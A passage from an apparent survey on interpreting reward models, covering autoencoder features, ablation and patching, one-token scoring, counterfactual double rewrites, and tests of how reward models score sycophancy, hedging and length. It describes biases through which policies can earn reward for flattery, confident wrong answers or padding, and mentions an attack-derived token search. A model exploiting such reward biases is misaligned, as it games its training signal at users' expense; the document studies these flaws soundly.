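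SARM explains only its own scores, so it is of limited use for finding out what an existing policy was trained toward. Training a SARM on the original reward model's preference pairs would not settle the question, because two reward models can fit the same pairs while relying on different features. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds a new reward model from selected autoencoder features, but it passes them through a small neural network, so its score is not a simple sum over features as SARM's is.

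### Looking for a particular feature

An investigator who already suspects something can search an existing reward model for it, by comparing internal states on answers that differ in that respect. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' internal states. For each feature, they added up its activity over all the preferred answers (P) and all the rejected ones (R), and calculated

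s = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

A value near 1 means the feature is active almost only in preferred answers, and a value near −1 means the reverse. C, the average of P + R over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and 32 received the highest mark.

To test whether these features were useful, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs and dropped the 4% that seemed to teach the least about safety. The smaller model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when they dropped pairs at random. The larger model's rose from 94.9% to 96.5%, compared with 94.3% for random removal. So the features track something about safety, though the gains are small. The measure s also leaves out the reward head, so a feature could be far more active in preferred answers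 and still have no influence on the score.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) intervened on the score. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and a plain copy of each with the same words. They ran both versions through an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted one. Most of these features were in layers 1 to 3, where a network handles surface patterns. They then set the top ten features to zero each time a reward model scored an answer.

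They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. Ablation raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average on the hard questions, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the easy questions, where the right answer has the better formatting, and changed it by only about 1 point where both answers share a format. We would expect this pattern if the reward models had been scoring answers partly on their formatting and the ablation reduced that effect.

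Before the ablation, the six models averaged 88% on the easy questions and 46% on the hard ones, a gap of 42 points that is due to style. Ablating the ten features reduced the gap to about 30 points, so they accounted for roughly a little under a third of the effect of style. The rest may come partly from differences of style other than Markdown.

Sun and colleagues got much worse results when they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain states without splitting it into features. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, not far from guessing, evidently because the average difference included much that the models needed to judge content. Features also didn't carry over cleanly between models. Ablating the features found in Skywork's reward model raised the accuracy of another model, Tulu, from 34% to 62% on the hard questions, but cut it from 92% to 54% on the easy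 ones. The two models share an architecture and probably represent formatting similarly, but their scores depend on it to different degrees.

### Contributions that don't predict effects

Ablation requires running the model again for every feature or block, whereas contributions can be calculated from the formula for the score with almost no extra computation. In Nadaf's tests, calculating the contributions for one pair took about 10 seconds, and intervening on all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes. Using contributions instead would save most of that time if the blocks with large contributions were also the ones that affect the score most when changed.

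Nadaf checked this on two open reward models, a Skywork model and ArmoRM, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For each of three preference pairs, one about helpfulness, one about correctness and one about safety, Nadaf ranked the 64 blocks in two ways. The first ranking was by the size of each block's contribution. The second was by *activation patching*, which replaces a block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one, runs the later layers, and records how far the score moves. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

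The mean correlation between a component's contribution and its patching effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. The six individual values ranged from −0.445 to +0.125, so a large contribution never reliably indicated a large effect. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks made the largest contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), while the first two feed-forward blocks (30.3 and 11.5) and the first attention block (6.1) had the largest patching effects.

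The two measurements capture different things about a block. A contribution counts only what the block adds directly to the final state. An early block adds little directly, but every later layer depends on it, while a late block can be replaceable because other blocks carry the same information. The patching effects are also suspiciously large. A change of 30 points is several times the typical gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness pairs. Swapping in the first block's output from a different text may have disrupted how the model reads the text, in which case the effect shows that the model needs the block to process any text and is not evidence about preferences.

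The test used only three pairs per model, and ArmoRM complicates it further because its head has 19 outputs and Nadaf's analysis uses their average direction. The test also covered whole blocks rather than autoencoder features. Nadaf's library can calculate alignments for those features, but the paper lists that experiment as future work.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, come closer to testing features. They studied five reward models and attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the feature that best matched an attribute had an average correlation of only 0.26 with it. Training the autoencoder to assign a feature to each attribute raised the average correlation to 0.55.

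They then edited the reward head by removing the part of w that pointed along a feature's direction d. If the score depended on an attribute through d, this should have made the model less biased, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points on each of three benchmarks. When they instead removed the direction in which the internal states moved as the feature became more active, accuracy rose by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

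A feature can therefore detect an attribute fairly well while its direction gives almost no control over how the attribute affects the score. As answers get longer, many parts of the internal state change together, and d captures only some of them. The better-performing edit also removes whatever else usually changes with length, so its success doesn't prove that length alone was responsible. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes linear directions for length and expressed uncertainty, and has the same problem.

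Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *HARVE* about faults that look alike. They collected pairs of legal and compliance answers in which one version had a planted flaw, such as fake authority or missing caveats. For the pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed version, they calculated the direction in which its internal state shifted. Removing these directions from the model's head raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average across eight models. The directions for different flaws could not be reduced to a single one, so a label such as "reward hacking" would cover several separate mechanisms.

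### Agreement, confidence and hedging in one model

The results for the Skywork model show that a direction with a plausible name is easy to misread. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts by comparing internal states on contrasting answers, then measured the cosine between each direction and the reward head. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

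| Concept | Cosine with the reward head | Score change per unit added | Probe on paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.00 | Sycophancy lowers the score (2 pairs) |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.91 | Length lowers the score (3 pairs) |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.85 | None |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.83 | None |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.77 | Confidence lowers the score (2 pairs) |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.71 | None |

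The agreement direction has the largest cosine, and adding it to the model's internal state raises the score. This doesn't show that Skywork rewards sycophancy, because the model strongly preferred the less sycophantic answer when it scored pairs that differed in sycophancy. The direction results and the model's preferences also conflict for the other two concepts with a matching probe. Confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposites, both have positive cosines.

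The third column largely repeats the measurement in the second, so it isn't independent causal evidence. For all six concepts, the score change is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. This follows from the formula for the head if the direction is added near the end of the network, where the score change is the cosine times a constant.

The probes are also weak evidence, since two pairs can't establish a preference. Agreement also differs from sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is often the best answer. Still, sampling error in the probes wouldn't explain why opposite concepts both point the same way. A likely reason is that the directions overlap. Nadaf found that Skywork's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another. The concept directions may likewise share a large component, perhaps how fully an answer is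 developed, which could be what the head rewards.

It is also possible that hedging really does raise the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues compared legal answers with versions that left out the appropriate caveats. A Skywork model of the same size preferred the version with caveats 63% of the time, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did so only 21% of the time.

Two faults can also be impossible to separate when their directions overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting length and answers exploiting sycophancy occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space. A detector trained on one kind also caught the other, and a policy that learned to exploit one did more of both. An investigator who found a direction in that region could have labelled it as either length or sycophancy.

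### What a feature label supports

A language model writes most feature labels after reading the passages where each feature was most active. This works fairly well for broad categories. When Shi and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate 500 features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale, over 80% of the ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than two points. But a relevance rating doesn't measure how the feature affects the reward model's score.

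For example, GPT-4o described feature 1472, the top-ranked feature in that study, as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s value is 0.59, so it is considerably more active in the *preferred* answers. This is probably because the feature responds to the topic, and safe answers often name the harm in order to reject it. Read literally, the label would instead mean that the preferred answers promote harm.

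Labels can also overstate what a feature represents. SARM has a positively weighted feature labelled as ethical considerations. The passages that activate it include advice about privacy but also the stock closing line "feel free to ask". If the closing line accounts for much of its activity, the model is partly rewarding a pleasantry. In SteerRM, an automatic label described one feature as marking sections that highlight key attributes, but every example shown was text in bold. A label that fits one wording may also not fit another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, suggest that reward models contradict themselves when someone rephrases an answer because they rely on features that predict preferences but are brittle under small changes in wording.

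Suppose an investigator finds a feature labelled "agrees with the user" active in the reply that drafts the request for antibiotics. The label is a reason to write test answers. If the feature comes from the state that the head reads, a positive alignment with the head also shows that the feature added a certain number of points to this reply's score. It doesn't show that, without the feature, the reward model would stop preferring the reply.

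Ablating the feature can test that. If removing it closes a third of the score gap between the agreeing reply and the correction, the score depends on the feature, and the other two thirds of the gap has some other source. The feature might still respond to warmth, or to doing what the user asked, rather than to agreement. To distinguish these, the investigator could check whether it is inactive on a warm correction of the same length and active on a curt reply that agrees.

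Even a feature that passes these tests could belong to any of the three targets. A user with a confirmed bacterial infection may also ask for antibiotics, and agreeing would benefit them. If the feature raises the score for agreeing equally in both cases, the model may have learned that raters like agreement, or it may have learned to agree from pairs in which the user was usually right and then done the same when the user is wrong. The feature's activity would look the same either way, so the investigator would have to check which answers the raters chose in preference pairs where the user was mistaken.

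## Measuring a reward model's preferences from its scores

An investigator can learn a good deal about a reward model without looking inside it, by comparing the scores it gives different answers. Only scores for the same prompt are comparable, so the prompt has to stay fixed while the answer changes. The investigator can score every possible short answer to a question and look at the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, or change one thing about an ordinary answer and see how much the score changes.

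### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can score every possible one-token reply to a prompt, but not every possible paragraph. Reward models built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Nine ranked in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best-ranked model of its small size.

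Two models from the same developer gave very different results:

| | Gemma 2 reward model, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 reward model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Variants of "love" (about 4.6), "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom" (about 3.4), "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" |
| Lowest scores | "rape", "Hitler", "murderers", slurs (about −9.6) | ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3), other code |

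Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores reflect training against harmful answers, and the Llama model's reflect training for helpful ones. But both models learned from the same preference data, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Some of the difference in their extreme scores probably came from the networks the developer started with.

The human ranking used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and pick the one they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward model and the users put about 65% of pairs of topics in the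 same order, and two reward models about 78%.

The 0.29 is hard to interpret because the website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a looser question than the models did. The 0.55 is more informative because all the models got the same question. It shows that reward models with similar benchmark results aren't interchangeable, so an investigator can't study a convenient open model and assume that a lab's private model has the same preferences.

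Two other findings look like artefacts. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, although on some prompts only a minority of the models showed the effect clearly. Words for minority groups also scored very low. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of roughly 7,500 topics, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The models probably learned to penalise such words themselves because they appear often in the hateful answers that raters rejected and rarely in the answers they preferred.

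### Values inherited from the pretrained network

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined why the Gemma and Llama models differed. They used a word list from psychology that separates *agency*, or individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), from *communion*, or relationships ("love", "family"). They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst.

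On the positive questions, reward models that started from Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models that started from Gemma did. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to these words before either was turned into a reward model. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two networks, using the same preference pairs and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and at around 100,000 pairs the two models were much closer together. But two public reward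 models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the original network's language abilities.

We would expect this if few preference pairs contrast freedom with love, because training the reward model would then leave the network's existing bias in place. The bias toward "freedom" could still affect what the language model was rewarded for, but it would not be evidence of what the raters approved of.

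### What a one-word answer can show

These results come from scoring one-word answers, but reward models learn from full answers to ordinary requests, and no rater ever chose between "felicity" and "bliss". A very low score for "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever therefore doesn't show that the model would penalize a useful answer about the history of marriage law for mentioning gay couples.

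Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers limit what they can conclude. Their best replies are that the main patterns held across the 54 wordings and that longer answers gave similar results. They found the longer answers with a search method that attackers developed to break chatbots' safety training. It swaps one token at a time for another that raises the score. Code fragments again scored worst and love again did well, but the search produces answers that nobody would write. One of the highest-scoring was an ungrammatical string that praised "authentic Love" and signed off with "Cheers friend!" The search therefore addresses the worry about length but not about ordinary use, because a policy that stays close to its base policy would almost never produce such a string.

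The vocabulary search is therefore most useful for comparing reward models and for finding preferences that nobody thought to test. An investigator who wants to know whether a reward model favours length or flattery in normal answers has to start from such answers.

### Why correlation misleads

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature doesn't reliably measure a reward model's preference for that feature, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Suppose the negative film reviews in a collection contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will score the positive reviews higher on average, so the comparison will wrongly suggest that it rewards positive sentiment.

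We want to measure a feature's causal effect on the score, or how much the score would change if only that feature of the answer changed. Two answers that differ only in the feature are called a counterfactual pair. Real data almost never contain such pairs, but we can create one by asking a language model to rewrite an answer, adding or removing the feature and changing nothing else.

But language models change other things anyway. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. To show how much this matters, they took film reviews and added typos only to the ones that started with a vowel. They then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores, when it should have no effect. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose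 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

### Rewriting twice

Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. They asked GPT-4o to make the corrected review start with a vowel again. Both rewrites had clean spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel was zero, as it should be.

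The algebra is short. Suppose the score is the sum of a part f that depends on the feature and a part g that depends on whatever the rewriter disturbs along the way:

- Original: f(vowel) + g(typos)
- First rewrite: f(consonant) + g(clean)
- Second rewrite: f(vowel) + g(clean)

The original's score minus the first rewrite's score is f(vowel) − f(consonant) + g(typos) − g(clean), which mixes the effect of the vowel with the effect of the typos. The second rewrite's score minus the first's is f(vowel) − f(consonant). RATE averages this difference over many answers, so the rewriter's side effects need to cancel only on average.

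RATE works only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions and those changes add to the score separately from the feature. Reber and colleagues tested the method in two settings where they knew or could guess the right answer. As they raised the share of typos in the vowel reviews, the RATE estimate stayed near zero, while the simple comparison and the single rewrite drifted further from zero. The same thing happened when they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment.

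On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. This suggests that much of the reported "length bias" in reward models may come from how it was measured, because longer answers in the data are often better in other ways.

The double rewrite can't correct for changes that come with the feature itself. In the antibiotics example, an investigator might ask for a version of the agreeing reply that disagrees with the user. That version would have to say that antibiotics don't work on viruses, so both agreement and medical accuracy would change. Rewriting it again would reverse both changes. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, has separate error terms for accidental changes to the quality being assessed and for other unwanted changes, because a rewrite can pass every check and still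 contain either. Counterfactual pairs are therefore much better suited to studying the *manner* of agreement, such as opening with praise for the question, than its substance.

The investigator must also choose which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by having a language model read two scored answers and propose any behaviour that might explain the difference in score. It then tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Requiring both edits to change the score as predicted gives some protection against a rewriter that also improves the answer in other ways, since those improvements would raise the score even when removing the behaviour should lower it.

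GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. After He and colleagues trained a smaller model on the test results, its proposals passed 38 to 48% of the time. Clumsy rewrites may have caused some failures, but the low rates are a good reason to distrust any explanation of a score based only on reading the answers.

### Five features and three raters per pair

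RATE shows how a feature affects a reward model's score, but not whether people would agree with the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences to make that comparison. They chose five features common in text from language models: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and used the double rewrite to produce one version of each answer with the feature exaggerated and one with it removed.

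The questions depended on the feature. For length, structure and jargon, they used ordinary questions from LMArena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, but the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and asked three general language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to judge them.

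They report two measures for each feature:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature exaggerated. People have a skew too, and it is the natural standard for comparison.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people choose the flattering version in the first 50 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, whereas two parties choosing at random would disagree on about half.

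### Where reward models and people part ways

Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The average hides large differences between features.

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Most likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | Approval |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | Approval at most |
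| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Artefact |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Artefact |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Artefact |

A preference that people don't share is probably an artefact, and one that they do share is evidence of approval at most.

Jargon is the preference most likely to be an artefact. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when the double rewrite isolated the effect of jargon, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The training raters probably liked knowledgeable answers, which happened to contain technical terms, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves. Part of the difference could come from the audience, since the rewrites were meant to use language suited to experts and most of the people judging were not experts.

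Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices, which clearly favored the exaggerated features, and −0.12 for people's choices, which leaned slightly against them.

The result for length and the RATE finding that length bias is mostly a measurement error can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The reward models' 60.1% preference for longer answers is mild, but it is well above the 33.7% of people who preferred padding. A policy can therefore learn to write longer answers than people want even if the reward models favor length only slightly.

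On structure, the reward models largely agreed with people, conflicting with the majority of raters on only 12.6% of pairs. This suggests that much of the reliance on formatting that other researchers found inside reward models reflects the taste of raters like these. If the raters had preferred prose, as some in Community Alignment did, the same scores would have looked like an artefact. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

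### Flattery, and what matching people means

The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, so these tests show no sign that reward models exaggerate people's preference for flattery. But the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The human labels may be the reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far the three raters agreed, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous on a quarter of pairs and average 75%, or slightly less if some voted for a tie. The raters averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, compared with 85.7% for vagueness. For sycophancy and length, the majority vote on any single pair is therefore close to a coin flip, and a reward model could often conflict with it without being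 wrong. The overall preference percentages are more reliable because they average over about 100 pairs. They show that people clearly dislike padding but appear indifferent to flattery.

The instructions also kept the flattery mild by telling GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective but "not be over the top". The questions were mostly about opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, which have no correct answer, so agreeing with the user might be harmless or even polite. The test doesn't show what these reward models would do when the user is mistaken about medicine. That requires questions with a known right answer, like the ones in *One Bias After Another*.

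How well a reward model matches human preferences also depends on whose preferences it is compared with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user's claims, and whether each claim deserved validation. The preferred answer was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 on LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

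Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user's claim was valid and agreement was therefore appropriate. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, LMArena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. A reward model fitted to LMArena could therefore match its raters perfectly and still reward telling users that they were right to mistreat a friend. Compared with the Community Alignment raters' preferences, the same scores would look like an artefact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on a dataset in which most claims are valid can learn to favour agreement in general.

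### Language models as judges

The general language models used as judges differed more from people on flattery. They preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Their choices were also furthest from people's on length and vagueness.

Some developers now use language models as judges where they once used a trained reward model. This evidence suggests that the switch could increase the reward for flattery even if people's preferences haven't changed. The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their short instructions were only to pick the better response. A newer model with a detailed rubric might do better, or worse if the rubric included supportiveness, so an investigator would have to test the actual judge with its actual instructions.

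### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If a reward model learned to favour jargon because good answers happened to contain it, training on more pairs in which the answer with jargon is rejected should weaken that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs where neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary LMArena pairs.

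Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Most of the improvement came from two features:

| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
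| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The gains may not carry over well to other tests. As a baseline for BiasReducer, the method that edits the reward head, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on their own counterfactual pairs. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose by only 2 points on average, though one model gained 7.1 points and another lost 0.8.

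Retraining slightly worsened the reward models' match with people on sycophancy, raising miscalibration from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen the flattering version a little less often than people did, and the new pairs, in which flattery always lost, lowered their rate further. Both changes are within the margin of error, but the direction makes sense because the method reduces a model's preference for a feature whether or not that preference was too strong.

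Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection, which is accurate if the standard is what people choose. A developer who cares about what benefits people might welcome a reward model that favors flattery less than people do. These 100 pairs can't show whether the retrained models became better at resisting mistaken users or just colder to everyone, because none of the pairs records whether the user was right.

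## Separating approval from benefit

Agreeing with a user who is right is useful, so a reward model that scores agreement highly may have learned to reward either approval or benefit. To find out which, an investigator needs cases where approval and benefit predict different scores.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and guesses Sydney. A reward model that learned to reward agreement will score "Sydney" higher, and one that learned to reward correct answers will score "Canberra" higher. The investigator also needs cases where the user guesses Canberra, because a model that penalised all agreement would also score "Canberra" higher when the user guesses Sydney.

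### Right and wrong suggestions

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues ran this test on five public reward models. Three came from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth was an older, much weaker model built on the DeBERTa network. The multiple-choice questions covered school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), general knowledge (PlausibleQA) and assorted reasoning tasks (BigBench). The option a model scored highest counted as its choice.

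The researchers first scored the options with no suggestion from the user, and kept only the questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first. Then they added a line to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is", followed by a right or a wrong option. The filter matters because a user's guess is evidence, and moving toward it may be reasonable if the reward model can't find the answer. On the remaining questions, a switch to a wrong option must come from the suggestion.

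If raters always liked agreement and the reward model learned only that preference, it would always score agreeing with the user above disagreeing. A reward model that learned only what benefits the user would score agreement higher when the user was right and lower when the user was wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees with a right suggestion | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
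| *Pure approval pattern* | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 72.2 |
| *Pure benefit pattern* | 100% | 0% | 100 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B looks slightly better than Skywork-Qwen-8B when the user suggests a right answer, but worse when the suggestion is wrong. With wrong suggestions, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched from favoring the right answer to favoring agreement with the user on more than half of the questions, which is closer to the approval pattern. Skywork-Qwen-8B did so on about a quarter, which is much closer to the benefit pattern, though it still rewards a good deal of false agreement.

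A simple explanation for the intermediate figures is that the reward model adds a bonus to whichever option the user suggested. A bonus of 1.5 points for a wrong option would overcome a 1.0-point lead for the right answer, but not a 2.0-point lead. If so, AllenAI-Llama-8B's bonus was larger than the right answer's lead on 58.3% of the questions. The scores would then reflect both targets, and agreement with the user would decide the close cases.

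The bonus account also predicts 100% agreement with right suggestions, because a bonus can only widen the lead of an option that is already ahead. AllenAI-Llama-8B fits this almost exactly, but Skywork-Llama-8B dropped about one in ten right answers after the user endorsed them. Its training data may have taught it to penalize answers that echo the user, or the extra line may have disturbed its scores. Disturbed scores are the more likely explanation for DeBERTa, which dropped four in ten right answers when the user agreed with them. DeBERTa's small difference resembles the approval pattern, but its agreement rates are far below 100%.

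The averages also hide large differences between subjects. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions on 75.6% of the mathematics questions but 26.5% of the general-knowledge questions. Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate varied less, from 19.5% to 36.5%. A single label for a reward model, such as "sycophantic", may therefore be wrong for the subject an investigator cares about.

In this test, a high rate of agreement with wrong suggestions is good evidence that the scores don't track benefit. A low rate is less informative, because the scores could be tracking either benefit or the approval of raters who checked the facts. This distinction hardly matters for predicting what training rewarded on questions like these, but it would matter on questions the raters couldn't check.

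### Hedged right answers and direct wrong ones

Confidence needs a similar test. Fein and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer both directly ("The answer is…") and after the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If scores tracked benefit, the direct right answer would score highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. A hedge on a wrong answer is useful because it warns the reader to check. Raters who simply like confidence would put the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, and perhaps above the hedged right one too.

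The reward models mostly followed the confident raters. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher on only 0.7% of mathematics questions and 2.4% of MMLU questions. The main exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on general knowledge, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher on 62.6% of questions.

Hedging also made the reward models less likely to score right answers above wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, the right answer's win rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so a policy trained on these scores would earn more reward by guessing confidently than by answering correctly and admitting doubt.

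The penalty on hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it had got wrong. Marking down hedging could make sense on questions the model can answer, where doubt adds nothing, but that doesn't explain the penalty on the others. Movva and colleagues found that raters in several datasets reject uncertain answers, which also suggests that the penalty comes from rater approval. However, the test used only one stock phrase, "I'm not entirely sure", which reads oddly before an easy sum, so it doesn't show that the models would penalise a specific, well-placed caveat.

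### Padded right answers and concise wrong ones

To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. If scores tracked benefit, the correct solution would outscore the incorrect one equally often with or without padding.

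| Reward model | Concise right answer beats the wrong one | Padded right answer beats the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa has the common preference for long answers. It looks like a competent judge of mathematics when the right solution is the long one, but does no better than guessing when the right solution is concise. The four newer models lean the other way, and sometimes chose a concise wrong solution over a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently went too far.

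The penalty may partly reflect approval, since the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also disliked padding. But anyone who needs the solution is worse off with a short wrong one than a padded correct one, so a penalty this strong works against benefit. Part of the penalty may also be justified, because the small model that padded the solutions could have introduced mistakes that a reward model should mark down.

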